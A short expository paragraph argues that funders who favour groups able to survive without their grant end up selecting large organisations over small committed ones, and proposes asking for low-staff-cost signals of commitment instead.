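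A funder that checks groups' other income and prefers those able to survive without its grant will tend to choose large, established organisations and turn away small ones that care deeply about the issue but have no other funding. These small groups can't show their commitment by doing much unpaid work, because they have no spare staff. The funder would learn more by asking a group for something that takes little staff time, such as publicly backing its ally on a question that none of its own supporters care about.
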